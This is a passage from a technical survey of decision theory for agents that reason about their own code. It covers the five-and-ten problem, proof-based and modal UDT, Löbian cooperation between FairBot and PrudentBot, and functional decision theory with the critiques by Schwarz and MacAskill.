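A philosopher might object that material implication is a poor translation of "if" in ordinary speech, and that a theory has chosen the wrong conditional if it counts "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" as true merely because I don't take the $10. Slepnev and Nesov knew that most of their implications were true only because the antecedent was false. They relied on *provable* implication because they hoped the agent would be unable to prove these, but the five-and-ten problem shows that it sometimes can. The objection is right that material implication allows the error, but it would solve the problem only if there were a better conditional to use.

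The counterfactual conditional that philosophers already study, the obvious candidate, has the same defect on the standard account when the supposition is impossible. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, uses the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably could not have been fish. "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "if whales were fish, they would behave just as they do" seem to conflict, but the standard account counts both as true, as it does every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent. For a fixed program that returns 5, "if it returned 10, it would get nothing" is therefore true on this account too.

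So an agent of this kind needs an account on which some counterpossibles are true and others false. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that any decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs one. Mathematicians seem to use counterpossibles without trouble, for example when they ask what else we could compute if we could solve a problem that no program can solve. But their practice doesn't give an agent a rule it could apply to its own code.

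Slepnev wrote in 2011 that the bigger problem was to say exactly what separates a "silly" counterfactual from a "serious" one. A reader suggested two tests. Under the first, an implication is silly if the quickest way to prove it is to refute its left side or prove its right side outright. Slepnev answered that someone could tamper with the proof system to make some proofs longer than others, and lead the agent back into the same kind of Löbian trap. Under the second, an implication is serious if one can prove it without knowing anything about the agent. This is sufficient in Newcomb's problem, but the reader doubted that it was necessary. The second test also requires a clean division between the agent and the rest of the world. The proof-based approach was attractive because the agent could find its copies without being given that division.

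### Replacing the agent instead

A later proposal on LessWrong accepts the division and drops proofs about the agent's actual output. It treats the universe as a function that takes an agent as its input. To evaluate the $10, the agent constructs a modified version of itself that returns 10 in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before, then proves what the universe pays that modified agent. It does the same for the $5. Each modified agent returns a constant in this situation, so a proof about it doesn't depend on what the original agent will decide. The argument from Löb's theorem therefore doesn't go through, and the agent takes the $10 whatever order it searches for proofs in.

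One commenter agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem but objected that it is basically CDT, because setting the output by hand is the same operation as cutting the arrows into a node on a causal graph. The method might therefore fail on the problems that motivated proof-based UDT. The proposer replied that the aim was only to get very simple decisions right, and had already conceded that such an agent would defect against a program that cooperates only if doing so makes the other player cooperate.

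The comparison with CDT is only sometimes fair. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs whatever agent the universe receives as its input, replacing the agent also changes the prediction, and the method takes only the second box. If the predictor instead runs Nesov's `agent2()`, a separate program that gives the same answers, replacing the agent doesn't change the prediction, and the method takes both boxes. Benson-Tilsen had considered a similar substitution in 2014 and agreed that it would evaluate different policies correctly when the payoff depends only on the agent's action. The paper used only proofs about the agent itself because the aim was to understand agents that can recognize their own copies by deduction.

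Demski and Garrabrant also argue that these problems look easy to an observer because a written decision problem has a slot for the agent, and the observer can try different agents in it. In their view, defining that slot is most of the difficulty, and an agent inside the world has to do it for itself.

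## Proof-based agents that avoid the five-and-ten error

The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs by making it take any action it proves it won't take. Soares and Fallenstein achieve the same protection through the order in which the agent searches for proofs. Their procedure, Algorithm 1, takes as input an environment program `E` that computes an outcome, an agent program `A` that computes a policy, a finite list of policies, and a list of outcomes sorted from best to worst.

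```
UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each policy π, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves  A() = π → E() = o,  return π
    return the first policy
```

The agent looks for a policy that provably leads to the best outcome, then for one that provably leads to the second-best, and so on. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

Soares and Fallenstein run the algorithm on the blackmail story, in which a researcher predicts a trading program's behavior from a stolen copy of its original code. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 (no blackmail), −100 (the program pays) and −150 (it refuses and the virus runs). The algorithm starts with the outcome 0 and first checks whether PA proves that the policy Pay leads to it. PA does not, because a researcher who foresees payment releases the virus. The algorithm then checks the policy Refuse.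 The stolen copy runs the same code, so it would refuse too, and the researcher would hold back. PA can prove that Refuse leads to 0, so the algorithm returns Refuse.

### Why the agent does not fool itself

One step in that run needs a defence. The agent does not pay, so "Pay leads to 0" is true as a material implication, and the five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can sometimes prove such implications. But if PA proved this one, the algorithm would return Pay at its first test, the researcher would release the virus, and the outcome would be −100, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

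The general argument, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to Benson-Tilsen, applies when `A` is itself the program running the algorithm. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not adopt some policy π. Since a false statement implies anything, PA also proves that π leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent looks for proofs about that outcome first, so it finds this proof and adopts π, contrary to what PA proved. It seems to follow that PA can't rule out any policy, so the search order in effect builds in the chicken rule. If PA can't rule out any policy, it proves at most one outcome for each, because proving two different outcomes would rule the policy out. The agent then adopts the policy with the best provable outcome.

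This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the agent may find a proof about another policy first and stop before it reaches π. Take the ordinary five-and-ten problem, with "take the $10" listed before "take the $5". The agent first looks for a proof in PA that taking the $10 yields 10, finds one, and takes the $10. PA can verify this short run, so it also proves that the agent does not take the $5, and hence that taking the $5 would yield 10. This spurious counterfactual is harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome on its list or PA rules out none of its policies. Soares and Fallenstein appeal to the consistency of PA, but if π is not the first policy on the list, the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that PA is sound.

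According to MIRI's announcement, Benson-Tilsen's 2014 result that simple agents need something like the chicken rule is a corollary of an algorithm for predicting what an agent will do when its search order is simple and known to the agent. A shorter argument supports the same conclusion and makes no assumption about search order. Suppose an agent is not committed to taking a certain action whenever it can prove that it will not take it. PA can prove this from the agent's code, and by Löb's theorem it then proves that the agent does not take the action. The argument does not seem to depend on the action's utility, so it should also apply in worlds where that action has the highest utility.

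### Modal UDT and fair problems

Proofs about programs are untidy, so researchers soon moved the subject into provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb. Its sentences use "and", "or", "not" and "if", plus the symbol □ for "PA proves". In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2017), used this language to restate the agent that has a halting oracle. Fallenstein commented that the restatement allows researchers to study UDT and modal agents in one framework. *From halting oracles to modal logic* is a tutorial on turning the algorithm into formulas.

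In GL, an agent with *m* possible actions is a list of formulas A₁ to Aₘ, exactly one of which is true, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action *i*. A universe is a similar list U₁ to Uₙ, where Uⱼ means that the *j*-th best outcome occurs. A decision problem is a universe with a blank for the agent, and a decision theory is an agent with a blank for the universe. The decision theory may mention the universe only inside a □, because an agent can't run the universe that contains it and has to reason about that universe by proof. A fixed-point theorem of GL then guarantees that any decision theory takes exactly one action and gets exactly one outcome on any decision problem, and a computer can work out both.

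*Modal UDT* is Algorithm 1 in this language. It goes through outcome–action pairs, with better outcomes first, and takes action *i* at the first pair for which □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) holds.

Fallenstein asked when modal UDT does as well as any agent could. No agent can do well in a world that punishes it for its source code, so the question makes sense only for fair problems. Fallenstein called a problem fair if two agents that take the same action always get the same outcome, however they chose it. The formal condition, *provable extensionality*, is that GL proves (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)), where a and b are the actions of two agents and P is the problem. Any problem that only runs the agent, and never depends on what PA can prove about it, meets this condition. This includes Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs the agent's own program.

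Fallenstein proved that for every fair problem of this kind, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome if it searches for proofs in PA with φ added as an axiom. A fair problem assigns one outcome to each action, and the proof uses a φ that states all these assignments. Let *j*\* be the best outcome that any action yields, and *i*\* the first action that yields it.

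1. From φ and the fairness of the problem, the agent can prove that taking *i*\* leads to *j*\*. Its search therefore stops at this pair or earlier.
2. Suppose it stops earlier, at some pair (*j*, *i*). The agent takes action *i*, and because its axioms are true, it gets outcome *j*. So *i* really does yield *j*.
3. But (*j*\*, *i*\*) is the earliest pair in which the action really yields the outcome, so the search can't have stopped earlier.

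Here φ gives the agent the complete table of payoffs. The theorem shows that an agent with this table will use it, which the agent in the five-and-ten problem fails to do. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows, under a weaker assumption, that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on a fair problem. Modal UDT only has to be able to prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. The post also removes the need for a specially written φ. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For any modal sentence that has no blanks, some system in this series proves or disproves it, so modal UDT can use PA+*n* for a large enough *n*.

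### Evil problems and provers

No single value of *n* is enough for every problem. Fallenstein formalized an argument from LessWrong that every decision theory fails on some fair problem. For a given decision theory T, the "evil" problem computes what T would do on that same problem. An agent that takes the same action as T gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that takes any other action gets the best. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a simple agent that always takes a different action gets the best. The problem still counts as fair because T's action is fixed, so the payoff depends only on the agent's action.

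Modal UDT using PA therefore fails on its own evil problem. Modal UDT using a sufficiently strong PA+*n* succeeds on that problem, as the optimality theorem implies, but it is a different decision theory with its own evil problem.

In the discussion of Fallenstein's posts, one commenter argued that the rival wins only because it has done more computation than its victim. If someone told the victim what the rival would do, the victim could do equally well. An agent that chooses at random, in a way the universe can't observe, escapes the simplest evil problems. But one version with three or more options rewards whichever option the victim is least likely to choose.

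*Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the optimality theorem concerns whether *another agent* in the same place would have done better, whereas modal UDT chooses by considering what would happen if *it* acted differently. The evil problem counts less against T by this second test, because if T had returned another action, the problem's calculation of T's action would have changed too, and T would still have come second.

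The theorem no longer applies when the universe contains something that reasons about the agent by proof. Consider two universes in which an agent goes left or right. The agent wins in the first if PA proves that it goes left, and in the second if PA proves that it goes right. Always going left wins in the first universe, and always going right wins in the second. But no modal decision theory wins in both, even though it is given the universe as input.

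A modal decision theory mentions its universe only inside a □. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every such □ would be true and the theory would choose the same action in both universes. PA can prove this. So if PA also proved that the agent goes left in one universe and right in the other, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. These universes reward an agent for being predictable in a certain way, much as Newcomb's problem does, and aren't contrived to punish a particular theory.

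### Cooperation between different programs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that reason about each other by proof. In its version of the game, two programs read each other's source code and then cooperate or defect once. Earlier writers had found a program, here called CliqueBot, that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two identical CliqueBots cooperate, and a defector can't take advantage of either. But if two programmers write CliqueBot slightly differently, the versions defect against each other.

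FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each one's action depends on what PA proves about the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

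1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A, because this is how the two programs work.
2. So PA proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both proof searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. The theorem that leads an agent to take the $5 leads these two programs to the better outcome. Mutual defection doesn't arise this way, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

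The argument doesn't depend on the two programs being alike. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use incompatible axioms. For example, a FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one that uses PA+1. Two programs can therefore coordinate without being copies if each can prove enough about the other, which partly answers the question of what counts as a copy.

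Barasz and colleagues call an agent *unexploitable* if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, since it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. Its weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues defend calling this a weakness, which some readers will see as decency, with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could have mutated to make its host sicker, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the host does. With suitable payoffs the virus is a CooperateBot, yet people feel no obligation to repay it by spreading it.

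Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. The test needs the stronger system because of opponents like FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To show that there is no such proof, one has to assume that PA is consistent. The results are as follows, with the action of the program on the left given first:

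| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| **PrudentBot** | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues define a modal agent as one that acts only on what is provable about how its opponent behaves towards it and towards certain simpler agents. They prove that if such an agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with the agent, as CooperateBot does, so the agent cannot distinguish the two.

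PrudentBot looks like a good strategy, but it is hard to say in what sense it might be the best one. No program can do best against every opponent, because some opponent cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues found that the problem remains even among modal agents, which respond to behaviour and ignore other details of the code. TrollBot, a modal agent, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against programs that sensibly defect against DefectBot. More generally, for any two modal agents that ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

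A standard that considers only modal opponents can also miss real faults. JustBot cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can. Slow cooperators, variants of FairBot that rely on stronger and stronger consistency assumptions, pose another problem, because any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with those that are slow enough. Barasz and colleagues left open whether a useful definition of optimality exists. They thought PrudentBot was good enough for likely opponents, since a TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally.

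The programmers of FairBot and PrudentBot decided in advance which proofs should lead to cooperation, so these agents don't calculate the consequences of each action the way UDT does. This works in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious target. In games with several acceptable outcomes, the method doesn't determine which one the corresponding agents should aim for, so they still have to bargain over it.

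### Searches of limited length

FairBot as defined above may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) analyses a version that a computer could run. This version, FairBotₖ, examines only proofs of length up to *k* and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. When two FairBotₖ programs play each other, they defect if *k* is very small because they can't complete any proofs. Critch proved that they cooperate if *k* is large, although one might expect each to reach its limit without establishing what the other will do.

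The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches. Let φ[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*, such as "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". Suppose the proof system can prove, for all *k* above some value, that if φ[*k*] has a proof of length at most *k*, then φ[*k*] is true. Then for all *k* above some possibly larger value, φ[*k*] has a proof of length at most *k*.

Critch's theorem assumed that the proof system could do certain things efficiently, such as check its own proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) chose a specific system, PA with added symbols for the two actions, and proved that it had the properties they needed. They wrote the whole argument in the proof-checking language Lean, which verified that two bounded FairBots cooperate.

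They also settled a match that earlier work left open, between the bounded FairBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length, and the same swap turns each program into the other. So either both programs find the proof they are looking for or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because FairBot is unexploitable. Neither therefore finds a proof, so for any budget FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

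The theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough, but nobody has worked out how large. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses the underlying question as an open problem: given a proof of length *k* that a statement is true if provable, how long is the shortest proof of the statement itself? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much proof search the FairBots need to cooperate.

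Bounded agents have more trouble when they need to prove that another search fails, as PrudentBot often does. The unbounded PrudentBot can use PA+1 for this, but a bounded agent can only be given a larger proof budget. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of failure may not fit within the budget of the search that failed. They consider a program that searches for a proof, of length at most *k*, that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. No proof that short can exist, because finding it would make the program cooperate, so the search fails and the program defects. If a proof of that failure fitted within *k*, the program would find it and cooperate.

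Nobody knows how much longer such proofs must be. For any number *n*, the system can prove that it contains no contradiction of length up to *n*, but whether it can do so in about *n* symbols is an open question in logic. Some matches between quite simple programs depend on the answer, including the one between the bounded FairBot and a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. FairBot has to prove that this program's search for evidence against FairBot finds nothing, and it is unknown whether that proof is short enough for FairBot's length limit.

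### Where Algorithm 1 goes wrong

Algorithm 1 needs a halting oracle to determine when no proof exists, so it can serve only as a definition of the best choice, and even that definition is flawed. It can select a policy for its outcome only if PA proves what that outcome is. Suppose there are two actions, and the first is rewarded if PA is consistent and the second if it isn't. The first action is the right one, but PA can't prove that either is rewarded, so the agent takes its default action. A stronger system would solve this problem, but Soares and Fallenstein expected similar gaps wherever other agents search for proofs about what UDT will do.

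The algorithm also cannot handle chance. If a policy succeeds nine times in ten, adopting it implies neither success nor failure, so there is nothing for PA to prove. The agent could instead maximize expected utility conditional on A() = π, but that brings back EDT's problem with actions that have probability zero.

The most awkward case involves a program that isn't running the algorithm. Let `A` be a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". The best choice is "High". But PA proves that `A` returns neither "High" nor "Med", so it proves that each would lead to a payoff of 3. If "Med" comes before "High" in the list of policies, Algorithm 1 names "Med" as the best policy for `A`.

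UDT can't make this mistake when it analyses itself, because it would act on the misleading proof and so refute it. But the constant program returns "Low" whatever anyone proves about it. One might reply that such a program has no choices, so there is no question of which is best for it. Soares and Fallenstein considered this reply and asked whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and how complex a program must be to count as one. They had no answer, and doubted that logical implication was the right way to define what would happen if a program returned something else.

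## The view that a counterfactual is an intervention on a model

Algorithm 1 deduces what an action would lead to, and it fails on the constant program because anything follows from a false statement. Another approach extends the way CDT handles physical actions. The agent keeps a model of its situation, changes one part directly, and recalculates only the parts that depend on it. The agent can then suppose something false without being able to prove everything, because it never combines the supposition with all its other knowledge.

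This view is based on Pearl's causal graphs, in which each node stands for a variable and has a rule for computing its value from the nodes whose arrows lead into it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) drew such a graph for Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both its action and the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the second box, and from the action and the contents to the payoff.

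An EDT agent that conditions on taking only the second box becomes more confident that it is predisposed to one-box, and therefore that the box is full. It values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Pearl's intervention on the action, written do(Act = *a*), changes only what lies downstream of the action. The contents of the box are not downstream, so the probability *p* that it holds $1,000,000 stays the same. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both.

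### Intervening on the algorithm

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed intervening on a different node. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it carries out. The graph therefore needs a node for that computation, with arrows to every physical process that performs it. A TDT agent still updates on its observations, so it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The version that Soares and Fallenstein call graphical UDT uses the same kind of graph. For each available action, the agent sets the algorithm's node to that action, works out the effects on the rest of the graph, and records the expected utility.

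In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the causal graph has no path between the two players' actions. The logical graph adds a node for the shared algorithm, with an arrow to each player's action. Setting this node changes both actions together, so the agent cooperates.

Soares and Fallenstein also considered an opponent that copies the agent's action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The graph they wanted has a second node, X, for the chance element, and the opponent's action depends on both X and the agent's algorithm. An intervention on the algorithm leaves X as it was, so with the usual payoffs:

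- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent cooperates. An EDT agent would get the same numbers by conditioning, but the two methods can differ if the 80% has another source. For example, if the players' choices have matched 80% of the time by coincidence, the graph should have no arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent, and the agent should defect. So the recommendation depends on whether someone has drawn the right arrows.

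### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the fullest development of this idea. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe it as a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a genuinely new theory, although its formula closely resembles the one for CDT:

```
CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of  E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )
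FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of  E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )
```

`P` is the agent's probability distribution, `G` its graph, `x` what it has observed and `V` its utility. The `FDT(P, G, x)` on the right of the second line is the name of a node in the agent's model. The node represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure on these inputs, and the agent can include it in the model without knowing the node's value.

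Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation the graph should capture *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048 depend on the same function, although neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, and repainting one would not change the other.

The formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent conditions on what it sees, whereas an FDT agent uses it to select which node to set. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose the agent sees a full box. CDT and EDT both tell it to take everything. The FDT agent considers setting its response to a full box, and the prediction depends on that response. Let *q* be the probability that it would take both boxes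 on seeing the second one empty:

- take one box when it is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000
- take both when it is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000

The first is at least $990,000 and the second at most $11,000, so the agent leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, but they use this simpler one because the difference doesn't affect their examples.

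Their main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up with more of what they want. One example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue an agent dying in the desert only if the agent will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, an agent that follows CDT or EDT has no reason to pay. It can't honestly promise to, so the driver usually leaves it behind. The theories also disagree about Soares and Fallenstein's honest researcher, who sends a demand for money that is correlated with good news but doesn't cause it:

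| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | takes one box | takes both | takes one box |
| **Honest researcher's demand** | pays | refuses | refuses |
| **Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city** | refuses | refuses | pays |

In another example of how CDT treats predictors, Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted which city the man will be in and written it down. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. If the man follows CDT and expects to stay, he concludes that he would survive in Aleppo, but if he expects to flee, he concludes that he would survive in Damascus. Under one proposal, he settles at a 50.05% probability of staying, where both options look equally good if he values survival at $1,000,000. Someone then offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. The coin would give him a 50% chance of survival, but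 he declines because he calculates that he already has about that chance. An FDT agent recognizes that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the $1,000, but it would buy the coin if offered.

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which outcomes depend only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely, and give an example much like Fallenstein's evil problem to show why.

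### What the graph leaves open

Ideally, FDT would use an operation that takes any logical sentence, supposes it true, and adjusts everything else to fit. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define that operation, so their formula takes a graph of logical dependence as an input. CDT also takes a graph as an input, but Pearl explained how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, and nobody has done this for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and are unsure whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution.

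They still consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. This example is weaker than they need, because mathematicians in 2017 did not know whether the conjecture was true, and so were supposing something that might have been the case. By contrast, an agent that has traced its own code has to suppose something it knows to be false.

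Nobody has a procedure for drawing the graph from a physical description of the world. Someone must decide which transistors or neurons to merge into a single node, and CDT has this problem too. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that may overheat if it chooses an action that takes a lot of computation. A model with one node for the action leaves out the transistors that would produce the heat. Graphical UDT also requires separating algorithms from the machinery that runs them, and recognizing the same algorithm when it appears in a different form.

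In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same abroad as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if the convention there is reversed, it runs the same algorithm as the ordinary calculator. MacAskill argues that the physical process doesn't settle which description is right, and that the same is true of a predictor. On most accounts of computation, a physical system also runs a great many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might match FDT's algorithm under some mapping, and an FDT agent supposing a different choice would then have to suppose a change in that part of the economy too.

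A commenter replied that exact sameness doesn't matter. If the agent outputs "two-box" and its simulation outputs "deux boîtes", the useful interpretation pairs these outputs, because the payoffs depend on that pairing. This deals with the calculators, but someone who already understands the problem has to choose the pairing. In the discussion of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski argued that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations a brain performs needs facts about computation anyway, but agreed that the abundance of algorithms is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account.

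Even finding every copy of the agent would not determine how a change to its output spreads. The change clearly affects a program defined as "do what the agent does 80% of the time". Its effect on an opponent that relies on a rough model of the agent, and never refers to its code, is much less clear. MacAskill raises this problem with the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most realistic predictions of people work this way, and that FDT therefore abandons the intuition about Newcomb's problem that motivated it.

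FDT's defenders disagreed about how to respond. A MIRI employee said that taking both boxes is correct if the prediction rests on nationality, which the agent can't control. Demski suggested that the link might be partly logical. If 10% of Scots choose as they do because of a fairy tale they all read as children, then supposing that one of them chose differently might mean supposing that the whole 10% did. Demski sympathized with MacAskill's complaint and preferred to treat such cases as requirements for a future theory of logical counterfactuals. That is a reasonable research plan, but it uses judgements about the right action to choose the graph, so the graph can't independently support those judgements.

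MacAskill also objects that a tiny physical change could turn a mere statistical regularity into a predictor and so reverse FDT's advice. Demski answers that any theory that selects the best option will switch abruptly when two options are nearly equal. This is a good answer if the agent can be unsure whether an arrow belongs in the graph, since the expected values then change gradually, but it doesn't help if the arrow must suddenly appear at some degree of complexity.

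Soares and Fallenstein noticed that solving the spreading problem would make the graph unnecessary. The environment is itself an algorithm that contains the agent and determines its utility, so a general method for working out how "this program returns *a*" affects other algorithms would also work on the environment. This led them to proof-based UDT, which finds its copies without help but reasons badly about actions it can rule out. The graphical version avoids that failure only because its designer supplies the dependencies.

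### Objections to what FDT recommends

Other critics object to FDT's advice in cases where everyone agrees on the graph. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors then rejected it. (Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*, did appear in a philosophy journal.) The central example in Schwarz (2018), *On Functional Decision Theory*, is a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. FDT can tell the person to refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since this person is already being blackmailed and no available choice will change that.

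A commenter objected that FDT does pay if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case, in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000. A policy of paying costs $1,000. If the blackmailer targets refusers by mistake 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT refuses. If the error rate is above 0.1%, FDT pays. Schwarz accepted that FDT's advice depends on the error rate, but pointed out that FDT still refuses a $1 demand from a sufficiently reliable blackmailer.

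MacAskill's Bomb example is more extreme. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because a simulation of the agent took Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left even though the agent can see the bomb. This violates the principle that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should take the best one.

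Demski replies that policies should be judged by the probabilities in the problem's description. Agents disposed to take Left almost always find it empty and save $100, so that policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. On this view, objecting to the policy because of the bomb is like calling a bet at excellent odds foolish because you lost it. Another commenter noticed that the example doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, then an agent who does see one knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and under UDT it should take Right.

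Bomb is a strong test of whether choosing policies in advance is rational, but we can learn little from it about logical counterfactuals. Demski observed that one can write it as an ordinary one-player game tree and get the same recommendation by finding the best overall strategy. The dispute is about whether to evaluate an act from before or after the agent learns where it is.

Schwarz's *Procreation* does depend on the graph. Someone is deciding whether to have children. They know that having children would make their life miserable, and they have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist. They prefer a miserable existence to none, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in the same position remains childless and happy.

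Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, replied that the example punishes people for following FDT, whatever they decide, because it stipulates that the father follows FDT. One can test this by having the father follow the same theory as the child. A CDT father would have remained childless, so the CDT agent would not exist to enjoy the better life. Other commenters argued that the story is inconsistent, since the father's existence doesn't depend on his own choice as the child's does, unless the story extends back through every generation. Schwarz answered that the person needs only some reason to think the father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can analyse the case without paradox. Schwarz also asked for a proper application of FDT instead of informal remarks about linked decisions. Nobody can supply one without an account of how one output affects another, and that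 account is missing.

These examples also raise the question of what a decision theory evaluates. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thinks a theory should be judged by its results in each decision, however the agent came to face it. MacAskill would apply CDT to acts and characters separately. It could then be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski rejects this separation because the best procedure ought to recommend the best acts. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* described the debate as at an impasse and proposed treating FDT as a theory of commitment.

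### Impossible suppositions

FDT asks what would be true if a function had a different output, but no possible world contains that output. On the standard account of counterfactuals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the account counts every counterpossible as true. An FDT agent therefore can't use it to work out what a different output would lead to.

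Schwarz argues that mathematical practice supports the standard account. Someone who proves that there is no largest prime supposes that there is one and accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's supposition works like this, the theory fails. Soares and Fallenstein mention an example on the other side, the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. It seems right to say that internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, and this would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP.

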